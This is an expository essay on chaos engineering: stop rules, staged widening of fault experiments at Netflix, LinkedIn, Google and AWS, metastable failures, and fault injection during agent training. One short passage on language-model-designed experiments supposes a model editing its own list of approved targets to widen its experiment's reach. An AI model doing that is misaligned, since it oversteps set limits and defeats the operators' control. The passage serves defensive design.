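Error counts proved to be a poor signal for stopping experiments. Errors are much rarer than successful video starts, so a single device can distort the total. Suppose the earlier group, with 20 starts per second (1,200 per minute), normally has six errors per minute. A broken television that retries every five seconds adds twelve more per minute, which triples the count even though only one customer has a problem and the injected fault may not have caused it. Basiri and colleagues had to raise the error thresholds substantially to keep such devices from ending experiments.

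The higher thresholds weaken the stop rule where it would be most useful. Error counts are better than total video starts for detecting a fault that breaks playback only on a rare brand of television. If the brand accounts for 0.1% of viewing, the experimental group loses only about one of its 1,200 starts per minute. In one experiment, Tucker found that devices reported four errors for each lost start, because they retried automatically and logged every attempt. At that rate, the brand's failure adds about five errors per minute to the usual six. That nearly doubles the count, but one broken television can add more, so a threshold high enough to avoid stopping the experiment for that television will also miss the failure of the whole brand.

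Comparing the groups separately for each type of device could reveal the failure without adding more of the brand's owners to the experiment. In the example, the brand would have about twelve starts in the control group after ten minutes and none in the experimental group. If the fault had no effect, all twelve would fall in the control group by chance about one time in 4,000. But Netflix runs on thousands of device types, and with that many comparisons, even a result that rare is likely to occur by chance. Engineers would therefore need stronger evidence for each type, and would have to leave the fault active for longer to get it.

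Any measurement with few events has the same difficulty. In an interview for QCon New York's *UNBREAKABLE*, Tucker described adding more measurements to the stop rule and struggling to get a reliable signal from the scarce ones. False alarms interrupt experiments, and engineers who receive too many of them stop paying attention. As of 2021, Netflix still had no good live monitoring of signups and did not run this kind of experiment on the services involved. Tucker advised testing low-traffic services in some other way, because keeping users on a faulty version without being able to measure the effect puts them "in a really bad position".

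Automatically generated experiments created extra work. Before sending a result to a service team, a member of the resilience team had to confirm that the weakness was real, which Basiri and colleagues call time-consuming and tedious. Finding the cause could be even harder. Tucker gave Gremlin the example of a service deep in the system that returns a fallback. Every layer above it passes the fallback on correctly until it reaches a device that cannot handle it, so the only error appears on the device, several layers away from the injected fault. Netflix repeatedly switched the automatic runs off, even though they were finding problems, because explaining results had replaced designing experiments as the bottleneck.

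### Testing new software and data

ChAP's measurements work for any change that engineers can apply to one group and withhold from the other. By 2021 Netflix was using it to test new versions of software as well as faults. Tucker reports that an ordinary canary release took about 20 minutes to detect a problem, while ChAP took two to three minutes. A usable answer took at least two hours with an ordinary canary and about 45 minutes with ChAP. ChAP was faster mainly because it counted video starts every second instead of relying on indirect measurements taken once a minute. In one trial of a new service, ChAP stopped the experiment after about a minute. The new version returned a list in a different order, and devices that depended on the old order could no longer obtain a licence.

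*The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026), the most recent account, describes how Netflix extended the method to data. In one outage, part of Netflix's catalogue data became empty and playback failed, although nobody had changed any code. Netflix now tests each new version of the catalogue on real customers before publishing it. One cluster serves the current version and another serves the new one, and ChAP compares the two groups of users. The clusters run permanently, so the test does not have to wait for new servers to start.

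New catalogue versions arrive so often that the whole check has to finish in about ten minutes, while Netflix's usual canary analysis takes 30 to 60. ChAP's standard thresholds were too conservative for that time limit, so the team changed them, and it stops the test as soon as the live counts show a problem. Amados acknowledges that this gives up some statistical confidence for speed. This is easier to accept here than in a fault experiment, because a false alarm mainly delays a catalogue update.

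To check the system, the engineers deliberately corrupted catalogue data during business hours, with about 0.2% of global traffic in the test. ChAP detected the damage within 2.5 to 4 minutes, with ten times as many errors in the group that received the bad data, and the new version was not released. But the corrupted entries included high-profile titles that many people try to watch every minute. A missing record for an obscure film would prevent very few video starts, so a ten-minute test could easily miss it.

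## How do other organisations widen their experiments?

Outside Netflix, engineers often widen something other than the share of users. Ted Strzalkowski, a reliability engineer at LinkedIn, explained in a talk that engineers there can begin with a single page view and then move on to chosen members. Google's annual disaster exercise grew from small tests by individual teams to a simulated earthquake, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*, the company's own account in Communications of the ACM. For payment systems, InfoQ's *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems* recommends starting with services that no transaction passes through. AWS offers its customers a fault-injection tool with an automatic stop and lets them decide the order of the experiments.

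| Practice | What grows | Who approves | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | From the tester's own page view to members in an A/B test | Nobody named | A recovery plan, with no automatic rule named |
| Google | From one team's service to a data centre and an office campus | A technical team drawn from across the company | People in a command centre |
| Payment systems | From services off the transaction path to primary services | Compliance staff | Automated rollback |
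| AWS's tool | Whatever the customer chooses | Left to the customer | An alarm, if the customer sets one |

### From one page view to an earthquake

LinkedIn had about 10,000 microservices when Strzalkowski spoke. Some returned an error when they called another service for non-essential information and got no answer, so the member saw an apology page. Some teams had prepared default values or short timeouts for such cases, but others had not.

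LinkedIn's tool, LinkedOut, injects the fault in the library that its services use to call one another. It can delay a call, return an error without sending the request, or drop the request so that the caller waits until it times out. An engineer can use a browser extension to switch the fault on for just the page she is viewing. To extend it to other members, she sets up an experiment in the A/B testing system that LinkedIn already uses to compare versions of its product. LinkedOut acts after any product experiments have been applied, so the tester sees the page much as a member would.

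The service being called is unaffected, so its engineers don't get paged because of another team's experiment. But LinkedOut can't show how that service behaves when it is overloaded, even in a wider experiment. If LinkedIn raised the share of members in the experiment from 1% to 50%, the calling services would have to cope with many more failures, while the service that had supposedly failed would receive less traffic than usual.

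LinkedIn tested load separately and on a far larger scale, moving live traffic between its data centres every business day to simulate a disaster (Kehoe, 2018). Artificial load on individual services had not given the engineers enough confidence that a data centre could take the extra traffic. Netflix ran a similar exercise, Chaos Kong, every month.

O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme to 2006 and says that it started with role-playing exercises. When teams first ran tests, each tried failures specific to its own service, and the disaster meant to link the tests was purely theoretical. A later exercise took down the main servers for managing source code, which exposed several critical functions that depended on them and had no replica. After fixing these, Google's engineers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by taking a data centre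 offline.

Some teams responded by moving their services onto their own workstations. Those moves failed because the testers had also disconnected the Mountain View campus, which was near the imagined earthquake. The outage had also disrupted authentication, locking most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafés.

Fixing one weakness sometimes exposed another. In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. The first exercise could not have revealed that limit because too few people had found the plan.

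LinkedIn's A/B experiments can be widened by changing only the share of members included. In a single exercise, Google changed the number of systems, the type of failure and the people available to respond. This is more realistic, since an earthquake would also change all three at once, but it is harder to tell which change caused a new problem.

### Who decides to go further

At Google, a technical team drawn from several departments reviews every test, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. Communications of the ACM suggests first running an untried test in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but warns that the sandbox's configuration may differ from production and make the result less realistic. A team that already knows its service would not survive a test can declare a failure in advance and be exempted, but teams cannot declare a pass in advance.

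Google also raised its standard for tests over time. At first it asked only that the major user-facing teams write safe tests, and it accepted that some were not very useful. This got teams to take part. In later rounds it tolerated fewer low-value tests. Netflix's procedure, by contrast, requires a sound experiment before the first customer is affected.

LinkedIn seems to have required less approval. Strzalkowski doesn't mention a reviewer, and a questioner in LaunchDarkly's panel discussion called LinkedIn's and Netflix's tools "very self-service". This is weak evidence about LinkedIn's rules, but self-service suits a tool whose smallest experiment affects only the person running it.

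InfoQ's advice for payment systems comes closest to an explicit rule for widening experiments. A team should move to primary services only after it has defined the steady state, automated the rollback and obtained compliance approval. These conditions are easier to check than "some confidence", the condition in O'Reilly's first book on the subject. But a team could meet all three through preparation alone, without passing a single experiment. At Google, widening depends on results, because the company fixes what the last exercise exposed before staging a larger disaster, though this practice also doesn't specify how many successful repeats are enough.

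### From the alarm to the end of the fault

Google relies on technical experts in a central command centre to stop an exercise. They monitor all the tests, and reverse a test or repair the damage when something unforeseen happens. Even so, the exercises have caused accidental outages and in some cases lost revenue. LinkedIn, in its chapter of the 2020 book by Rosenthal and Jones, also calls for a simple recovery plan that can return everything to normal.

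AWS's Fault Injection Service can stop an experiment without waiting for a person to notice:

1. The engineer chooses a measurement that describes the steady state. AWS gives latency, processor load and the number of retries as examples.
2. She sets an alarm on it in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. The alarm can use a fixed threshold or look for values that are unusual given the measurement's history.
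3. She enters the alarm's identifier as a stop condition in the experiment template, which defines the experiment.
4. If the alarm goes off during the experiment, AWS's tool stops it.

The template must have an entry for the stop condition, but AWS's *CreateExperimentTemplateStopConditionInput* lists "none" as a valid value. An engineer therefore has to fill in the stop condition explicitly, but can still run an experiment with no automatic stop.

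Setting an alarm doesn't guarantee protection either. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests per second, of which 0.1% normally fail, and the alarm goes off when the error rate has been above 1% for three minutes. The engineers inject a fault that makes every affected request fail. If the fault reaches 5% of requests, the error rate rises to about 5.1%, and the alarm ends the experiment after three minutes and about 9,000 failures. If it reaches only 0.5% of requests, the error rate rises to about 0.6%, so the alarm doesn't go off, and all 3,000 requests affected during a ten-minute experiment fail.

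An alarm on the whole service is therefore least sensitive in the first and smallest stage, when the engineers know least about the fault. They could instead measure the affected requests separately, as Netflix does, and set the alarm on that group's error rate, which would be 100% in both cases.

Some faults are easier to undo than others when an experiment stops. AWS describes stop conditions as guardrails that roll back an experiment, and the faults it lists include added latency, packet loss, processor stress, forced failovers and terminated resources. Added latency is simple to end because the tool only has to stop adding it. A terminated server does not come back when an alarm stops the experiment, so something has to start a replacement. Requests that queued up during a delay may also keep the system slow for a while after the delay ends.

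*Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* by Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) separates stopping an experiment from restoring the system in its model of a chaos engineering platform. An abort monitor tracks measurements such as error rate and response time and halts the experiment when one crosses a threshold. A rollback handler then restores the steady state, for example by running a recovery procedure or returning to a saved snapshot.

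Engineers should measure how long recovery takes, as well as how long the alarm takes to fire. InfoQ reports a case in which switching to a backup took 93 seconds, even though the DNS record (which tells computers the address of a service) was set to expire after 60 seconds. Intermediate systems had cached the old address. A rollback that redirects traffic through DNS could be delayed for the same reason.

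### What two reviews of the field found

These are only a few organisations, and most of the accounts come from their own staff. Two reviews are broader, but they mainly cover what people recommend, with less on what they do. Fossati and colleagues collected the top results from Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing for searches on chaos engineering principles and best practices. They reduced 450 results to 181 distinct pages and then to 50, of which 32 came from vendors' websites. Vendors have a reason to write pages that rank highly, so the sample is probably a better guide to what a newcomer will read than to what experienced teams think.

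The reviewers assigned each page to the concepts it discusses. By a count of their table, 35 of the 50 pages discuss containing the impact, 21 (42%) discuss increasing complexity gradually, and 16 discuss running experiments in production. Yet Fossati and colleagues write that the sources "almost unanimously" suggest introducing more complex failures gradually and expanding the scope. That claim is defensible only if they mean that nearly all the pages that raise the subject agree.

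The table is also a little unreliable. For example, the reviewers' text cites a page by Ahamed as recommending gradual expansion, but the table doesn't list the page under that concept. Even with a few such corrections, the count would not rise from 21 to nearly all the sources.

The sources also mean different things by "gradual". Among those that Fossati and colleagues quote, Gunja recommends changing one variable at a time, and Andrades recommends moving from test environments towards production. Prithvi suggests increasing the blast radius until the experiment represents the system satisfactorily. Apexon advises scaling up if the team finds no issues. These are sensible habits, but the review reports no number of passes or minimum duration that a team should require before widening an experiment.

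Only three of the 50 pages appear in the table under both gradual increase and production. Many authors who recommend widening experiments gradually want to keep them out of production altogether, even though gradual widening matters most when experiments affect real customers.

Owotogbe and colleagues review 96 sources, 49 academic and 47 from practitioners. They describe injecting faults with a minimal scope at first, then increasing the impact while engineers watch how the system behaves. Before each run, the team should check that the system is healthy and that the rollback plan is in place. A platform can store the abort thresholds with the hypothesis and enforce them during the run.

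They also describe widening experiments to include faults whose effects the team is less able to predict. Engineers first test behaviour they understand well, then uncertainties they know about, and eventually failures nobody has foreseen. This is separate from scope and magnitude, since a fault can affect one user and still have an outcome nobody could have guessed.

In a table of core activities, Owotogbe and colleagues cite 25 sources for growing the blast radius and 12 for expanding to production, again with only three in common. The two reviews share an author, Damian Tamburri, and cover literature from nearly the same years, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between separate groups would.

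### Whether to experiment in production at all

The original principles of chaos engineering call for experiments in production, but many practitioners don't run them there. Fossati and colleagues quote authors who argue that only production has real traffic and that development and test systems can't imitate its load. Others prefer test environments because they are less risky, and Bhaskar claims they also offer the greatest gains. Among vendors, OpenText advises against experimenting in production, while IBM argues that production gives the most accurate picture.

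Google's earthquake exercise supports IBM's argument. The services that moved to workstations failed because they depended on one office campus, and few companies would think to copy staff workstations into a test environment. But finding such dependencies this way caused real outages at Google, and a smaller company may not have hundreds of engineers available to repair the damage.

Read together, three pages of AWS guidance describe a sequence of experiments that starts outside production and moves towards it. *REL08-BP03 Integrate resiliency testing as part of your deployment* recommends running controlled failures outside production first, to gain confidence. *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering* recommends regular experiments in production or as close to it as possible. *Forming a Chaos Engineering team* gives the same order but adds that introducing failures "is not for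 everyone". It reserves the practice for organisations that have a skilled team and either have strong availability requirements or must prove their resilience to someone else.

In its reliability checklist for Azure, its cloud service, Microsoft recommends chaos engineering principles, deliberate malfunctions and simulated load. Fossati and colleagues list Microsoft's guide among the sources that discuss experimenting in production and containing the impact, but not among those that discuss increasing experiments gradually.

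They conclude that production is generally preferable if engineers can control the fault injection, and that otherwise a team needs the most realistic test environment it can build. This is reasonable, but much of the dispute goes away once teams treat production as a series of steps. A LinkedIn engineer who breaks her own page view is experimenting in production, and so is a company that takes down a data centre, but the engineer's fault reaches no other member. A company without request-level targeting can't start with such a small step, so it has a much stronger case for starting in a test environment.

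### Experiments designed by language models

Language models can now design experiments too. ChaosEater, which Kikuta and colleagues presented in 2025, uses them throughout the experiment cycle for software that runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. The models define the steady state, choose the faults, write the experiment, analyse the result and change the system's configuration to fix the problems they find.

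In ChaosEater, a language model sets the scope of each experiment. ChaosEater injects faults with an open-source tool called Chaos Mesh, which reads each fault from a configuration file. The model writes a selector in that file to pick the pods (groups of containers) that the fault will hit, and this determines the blast radius. If the selector names a label that other services share, the fault reaches them too. The file is still valid, so Chaos Mesh runs it without reporting an error.

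People make the same mistake, and the safeguards in the platform model by Owotogbe and colleagues would apply to both people and language models. Before running an experiment, the platform checks that the configuration is correct and authorised, and it accepts only approved targets. If a language model writes the experiment, a person or a fixed rule outside the model should maintain the list of approved targets, because a model that could edit the list could widen its own experiment.

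## Does passing a small stage show that a larger one is safe?

Engineers who pass an experiment at 1% of users and move on to 10% are making a prediction. They expect that any serious problem at 10% would already have appeared, in a milder form, at 1%. After the last stage they make a bolder prediction, that the system will survive a real outage. Both predictions rest on four premises:

- Harm grows smoothly with scope.
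- The experiment affects only the users and machines that the engineers chose.
- The system has not changed in any important way since it last passed.
- The injected fault resembles the real one.

Each of the four premises has failed in practice. Practitioners have replies for all of them, some of them good, but smooth growth is the hardest premise to defend.

### Harm that jumps

The O'Reilly text compares its hypothetical retry storm, which began with one customer's phone, to the "bullwhip effect", in which a small disturbance sets off a self-reinforcing cycle. The example shows only that this is possible. Better evidence comes from research on metastable failures, in which a system stays down after the trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes the pattern from failures at Facebook. Brooker (2021) thinks the paper overstates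 the pattern's novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew of similar problems.

The jump can happen when a cache fails. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests per second behind a cache that handles 90% of requests. If the service receives 2,000 requests per second, 200 normally reach the database. Suppose engineers now make the cache fail for some users, so that all of those users' requests go to the database.

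| Users without the cache | Database requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | normal |
| 1% | 218 | normal |
| 5% | 290 | normal |
| 10% | 380 | overloaded |

Customers notice almost nothing at 1% or 5%. At 10% the database falls behind, and requests time out before the application can store the answers in the cache. Old entries expire without being replaced, so the cache handles a smaller share of everyone's requests. If that share falls below 85%, normal traffic alone sends the database more than 300 requests per second, and the overload will continue even after the engineers end the experiment.

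Huang and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure with a real database and cache. At low traffic, the system recovered even after they wiped the whole cache. At higher traffic, losing only part of the cache kept the system down for the full hour they waited.

They found an equally sharp boundary for magnitude and duration. They ran a MongoDB database on three servers and briefly took processor time away from the main one. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times.

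| Processor time removed | Duration | Requests per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, retries pushed the traffic to about 20,000 requests per second, and the database completed only about 600. It was still down when the run ended after 500 seconds. An engineer who had raised the magnitude in steps to 78% would have seen a brief dip and a full recovery, and had good reason to go on to 80%.

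The last row of the table matters for the timing of experiments. ChAP runs experiments only in office hours, but people watch most in the evening, so for viewers in the engineers' time zone it tests the system when there is more spare capacity than at the peak. Huang and colleagues describe a case at Microsoft Azure in which low traffic may have hidden a defect. Engineers released faulty code on the Friday before a holiday weekend, and the system coped until normal traffic returned and overwhelmed it.

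### Aborting may not end the failure

Stop rules are meant to limit the damage when a larger stage goes wrong. They work well if the harm ends when the fault is removed, but a metastable failure continues after that.

Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, describe a routine load test that the company ran on a mature service during a busy day. Traffic peaked about 48 minutes into their record, and the success rate began to fall. Operators started cutting the load at 83 minutes and cut it further at 106. By then traffic was more than 20% lower than before the peak, yet the queue of waiting requests was more than 50% longer, and the success rate was still falling. Waiting requests took up memory, so the software spent more time reclaiming memory and less time handling requests, which lengthened the queue further. The service recovered only after operators restarted it. Customers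 were in little danger because the operators were watching closely, but the example shows that the damage from a test can continue after the test is aborted.

Reports of real outages support this. Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, to which they added the one at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of them. Where they could find a duration, most of the outages lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted three days. Because they were looking for this type of failure, the total is weak evidence of how common it is. Better evidence comes from Amazon, where they counted at least 4 metastable failures among 15 major outages in a decade.

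An abort condition therefore needs a recovery action, such as turning away part of the traffic or restarting servers, even if engineers widen the experiment more slowly. They should test that action before the experiment, because they will need it when the system is least able to handle unexpected problems.

### How engineers can look for the jump

Concentrated experiments partly address this problem because they reveal limits within a server. But the database in the cache example is shared, so it would receive the same 218 requests per second whether the 1% of users were concentrated or spread out.

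A better reply is to measure spare capacity as well as harm. In the example, every additional 1% of users adds 18 requests per second to the database. An engineer who plots the first two stages can predict that the database will run out of capacity between 5% and 6% of users, even though video starts look normal until then. This works only if she already knows to watch the database.

Huang and colleagues derive a level of load below which no trigger can cause a lasting failure. This level is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which its feedback loops can multiply the load or reduce the capacity. If retries are the only feedback loop and clients retry at most twice, one request can turn into three, so the system is safe below a third of its capacity. The limit falls to a fifth with four retries, as in the MongoDB experiment, and no load is safe if retries are unlimited.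 Most companies run well above such limits because idle servers cost money, and Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that staying below them is sometimes impossible.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) doubt that testing alone will find these failures, because they depend on too many settings and on the random arrival of requests. They propose starting with a mathematical model that runs in seconds, then checking its predictions in a simulation that takes minutes and an emulator that takes hours. Engineers would stress the real service only after these checks, at the point where the model predicts collapse.

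Their example has one server that can handle 10 requests per second and clients that send 5. The clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry up to five times. In the simulation, traffic rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the server's queue can hold 150 requests, the service stays stuck for the remaining 30 minutes. If it can hold only 35, the service recovers.

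The longer queue causes the failure, though it looks like the more cautious design. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, by which time the client has given up and sent another request, so the server spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. With a queue of 35, the wait is at most 3.5 seconds, and the answers still arrive in time.

The models have to leave out some details. After the surge, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests in the emulator than in the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues were still looking for the reason. They accept that a model has little practical value until a test on the real service confirms it. But their method has a clear advantage over widening by fixed steps because it gives engineers an estimate of the safe limit before they reach it.

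Testing services one at a time can also miss failures caused by how they interact. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to parts that each recover properly alone but disturb one another when combined. In a retry storm, the client retries to get its answer and the server works through its queue in order. Each behavior is reasonable, but together they fill the queue with copies of requests that the server has already answered. Most of ChAP's automatic experiments disturb one call between two services, so they could all pass in a system that can fail this way.

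This analysis also leads to a more precise repair than cutting traffic. The server can avoid the storm by keeping retries in a separate queue and handling original requests first, without making customers wait longer between retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. An abort condition based only on response times or failed requests could miss this kind of failure.

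### Experiments that escape

Some of Netflix's small experiments cascaded beyond the limits engineers had set and needed emergency stops, though the O'Reilly authors don't say how often this happened or how many customers it affected.

To set the blast radius correctly, engineers need to know how well the system isolates the fault, which is often what they are running the experiment to find out. Better tools can't fully remove this circularity. The authors call everything a fault can bring down its "failure domain", and they report that teams are often surprised by which resources their services share. Some teams believed their services were not critical, then caused outages because nothing contained the failure.

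If a fault spreads beyond the experimental group, comparing that group with the control group may also fail to reveal the problem. Suppose a fault injected for 1% of users overloads a shared database, and a fifth of video starts fail in both groups. The comparison would show no difference. ChAP's planned limit on errors in the control group would help here. Any team that relies on a control group needs a similar limit on errors across the whole system, because the comparison is informative only while the fault can't reach the control group.

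Netflix's engineers reply that they were able to stop these experiments, and that a small amount of harm now is better than a major outage later. The second claim can be tested with invented figures. If a fault stops half the video starts of 1% of users for three minutes, the loss equals about one second of a total outage. A three-hour outage would lose as many starts as 12,000 such experiments, so the trade looks excellent as long as the experiments stay contained. But one that escapes and takes the whole service down for ten minutes would lose as many as 667 ordinary ones. The case for experimenting therefore depends much more on how often experiments escape than on how much harm a normal one does.

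### Passes that go out of date

Netflix's engineers, writing for O'Reilly, say that even after a system passes a test, "the confidence in a result decays with time". They assume that any change might matter, since nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

The decay can be fast even when each change carries little risk. As a rough illustration, suppose engineers make 300 changes a day and each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a particular fallback. The chance that at least one has broken it is about 19% after a week and 59% after 30 days. The true rate is unknown and surely varies between services.

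Repairs can make a system more fragile. Huang and colleagues describe a 2014 failure of Amazon's SimpleDB database in which storage servers overloaded a locking service with retries, then stopped retrying and shut down. Engineers blamed the slow recovery on the servers' shutting down, so they decided that servers should keep retrying. That helps after a short interruption but adds far more load during a long one. At Spotify, engineers responded to a retry storm by logging more details about failed requests. In a later incident, the extra logging increased the work each retry required and added to the overload. A team that fixes a weakness should therefore repeat the smaller stages before it returns to the stage that failed.

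Practitioners respond by automating their experiments. The O'Reilly book recommends ideally running experiments with every change, so that engineers can trace a new failure to the change that caused it. It contrasts this with annual exercises, after which engineers have to investigate almost from scratch. ChAP partly meets the ideal by repeating experiments periodically.

Automatically repeating a stage renews only the evidence from that stage. If a team tests on 1% of users every week but last tested on all of them a year ago, its evidence about fallbacks is current but its evidence about total load is a year old. Load can become dangerous without any change to the software. In the cache example, growth from 2,000 to 2,500 requests per second would lower the breaking point from between 5% and 6% of users to about 2%.

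### The wrong fault

Widening an experiment cannot correct a poor choice of fault. Basiri and colleagues describe an experiment at Netflix in which they made calls to a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers was registered in the directory that other services use to find it, so callers had no address to send requests to. The fault-injection tool could produce only one type of error at each point, so it could not have tested both a returned error and a missing address.

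The example casts doubt on a claim in the O'Reilly text, which argues that failing calls to a service has a "multiplying effect" because one experiment covers many causes. By this reasoning, a system that survives the experiment should also survive faulty code in that service, overload, a wrong configuration, or somebody disabling the service by accident. This is often reasonable, but it fails when the cause changes what the caller experiences, as seems to happen when a service vanishes from the directory.

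The same authors recognise part of the problem. They tell engineers to inject root causes as well, because only those reveal which services share a resource. They also recommend going beyond errors and delays, and list real events such as corrupted data, sudden changes in traffic, and servers that wrongly believe they have the latest information. Few of these are as easy to limit to 1% of users as a failed call. Engineers are therefore likely to test most often the faults they can contain best, whether or not those faults cause the worst outages.

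### Whether the practice prevents outages

The best-known success is Netflix's response to the failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database on 20 September 2015. Huang and colleagues say the incident lasted about four and a half hours and that retries helped sustain it. Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited Chaos Kong, its regional failover exercise.

The exercises plausibly helped Netflix, because moving traffic away does not require engineers to understand the fault and so helps even when nobody has tested for it. But a single case cannot show how much the exercises contributed, since Netflix could already run its service from several regions and had engineers who knew how to switch between them. A better test would compare Netflix with a company that had the same arrangement but had never practised using it. Companies also have more reason to publicise an outage they survived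 than one that happened despite their exercises.

Counts of weaknesses are a little more systematic. Basiri and colleagues report that automatic experiments revealed wrongly set timeouts and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. They conclude only that these weaknesses "could lead to outages". Some might never have caused one, and engineers might have found others by reading the settings, as they did with some of the timeouts that Monocle displayed.

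Measuring prevented outages would be slow at any one company. A company that averages one major outage a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year, even if nothing improves, and a 5% chance of having none in three years. A better study would introduce experiments to many teams in a random order and compare minutes of outage, including those the experiments caused, while also counting the engineers' time. The maturity model in the 2017 O'Reilly book lists the ability to project lost revenue from experiments only at its most advanced level, so few programmes were expected to measure even that cost at the time.

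Good evidence shows that chaos experiments find real defects, but it is much less certain how many outages they prevent. Netflix's results do not show whether widening experiments in stages works better than repeating the same small ones.

### Working backwards from success

Peter Alvaro starts instead by asking which faults are worth injecting. In his chapter of Rosenthal and Jones's book, he argues that computers should develop the hunches about how a system might fail. A random search would waste most of its attempts on combinations of faults that could not affect the request.

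The method, called lineage-driven fault injection, begins with a request that succeeded and works back through the services that made it succeed:

1. Software records which services contributed to the successful result.
2. It looks for the smallest set of faults that would block every known route to that result.
3. It injects those faults and repeats the request.
4. If the request fails, the engineers have found a weakness. If it succeeds, the system must have used another route, so the software adds that route to its records and returns to step 2.

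Suppose that Gallery needs a ratings service to choose the rows on a customer's Netflix home screen. The known route uses Gallery and ratings, so failing either should block it. The software fails Gallery, but the customer still gets rows because API reads an older set from its cache. There are now two known routes, and the software can block both by failing the cache together with either Gallery or ratings. If API then returns the standard rows that everybody can see, the software has found a third route. If API returns an error instead, the software has found a combination of failures that breaks the home screen.

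The software searches for a solution to the formula "(Gallery or ratings) and cache", where each name means that the service fails. Failing the cache alone is not a solution, because Gallery would still provide the rows, so the software skips that experiment. Standard solvers can handle far longer formulas.

Skipping it is efficient but assumes that the request will succeed as long as Gallery works. A cache that hangs might still hold up the request. The method also depends on complete records and on a repeated request behaving like the original, and neither is certain in a system that changes all day. Alvaro and colleagues adapted it for Netflix's production system in 2016, using the company's tools to record requests and inject the faults. Their results, like ChAP's, cover failures found and do not measure outages avoided.

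Alvaro's method is much better at finding dangerous combinations of failures than Monocle, which tests calls one at a time. It can also do much of its work with a very small blast radius, because it only needs to know whether one kind of request succeeds. For the same reason, it is of little use for detecting overload. The record of a single request shows which services it used, but not how many other customers are about to retry. If the software finds that losing Gallery and the cache together is harmless for one test device, engineers still have to widen the experiment or model the load to learn whether the standard rows can serve everyone at once.

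## How do current methods raise fault severity while an agent is trained?

In May 2026, Chen, Cai and colleagues from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and several universities published *Learning to Act under Noise*. They argue that agents do badly in real use partly because they were trained with clear instructions and reliable tools. Their method, NoisyAgent, starts an agent on tools that always work and adds faults as the agent learns to handle them. It compares clean and perturbed rollouts of the same tasks to determine when to raise the share of rollouts that contain faults and the difficulty of those faults.

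### Faults from users and from tools

During training, a language model plays a customer who asks the agent for help. To create a user fault, the software rewrites the customer's instructions before the rollout begins. The customer may then be vague, change their mind halfway through, or add irrelevant details. The customer's goal stays the same, so the agent can still complete the task.

During the rollout, the software injects tool faults by replacing randomly chosen tool results with errors, truncated responses, wrong or inconsistent information, or responses padded with unnecessary details. According to the paper's formula, it alters the response after the tool has produced it. If the agent asks for a refund and sees an error, the refund may have gone through anyway, and a second request could issue it twice. This is useful to practise because real networks sometimes lose responses in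 the same way.

### Scoring clean and perturbed rollouts separately

NoisyAgent builds on a family of reinforcement learning methods that began with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task many times, and the software compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's group-relative advantage:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the choices in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The software also limits how far one update can change the model.

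If clean and perturbed rollouts shared a group, the agent would gain or lose credit for conditions it did not choose. NoisyAgent therefore computes the advantage separately for each kind:

clean advantage = (r − μ_clean) / σ_clean

perturbed advantage = (r − μ_noise) / σ_noise

Suppose the agent makes 32 clean and 32 perturbed attempts at a task, and succeeds in 24 of the clean ones and 8 of the perturbed ones. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages are:

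| Rollout | One shared group | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, succeeded | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, failed | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Perturbed, succeeded | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Perturbed, failed | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In the shared group, the perturbed rollouts have an average advantage of −0.5, so training would on balance discourage what the agent did in them, including sensible reactions to an error. With separate groups, the average advantage is zero for each kind of rollout, and recovering from a fault gets three times the advantage of succeeding without one.

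### The widening rule

The clean rollouts also work much like Netflix's control group. NoisyAgent subtracts the success rate on perturbed rollouts from the success rate on clean rollouts of the same tasks, which gives the robustness gap. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. All rollouts are clean at first.
2. The software introduces mild faults into a small share of them.
3. It measures the robustness gap for each type of fault.
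4. When the gap for a type falls below 0.05, or five percentage points, the software raises both the share of rollouts with that type and its difficulty. For tools, difficulty means how often a result is altered. For users, it means how severe the odd behaviour is.
5. The software keeps doing this, but never perturbs more than 50% of the rollouts.

Chen and colleagues' published rule only raises the level, and they do not give the size of each increase. They also don't explain what triggers the first perturbed rollouts. The gap can't trigger them, because there is no gap until some rollouts contain faults.

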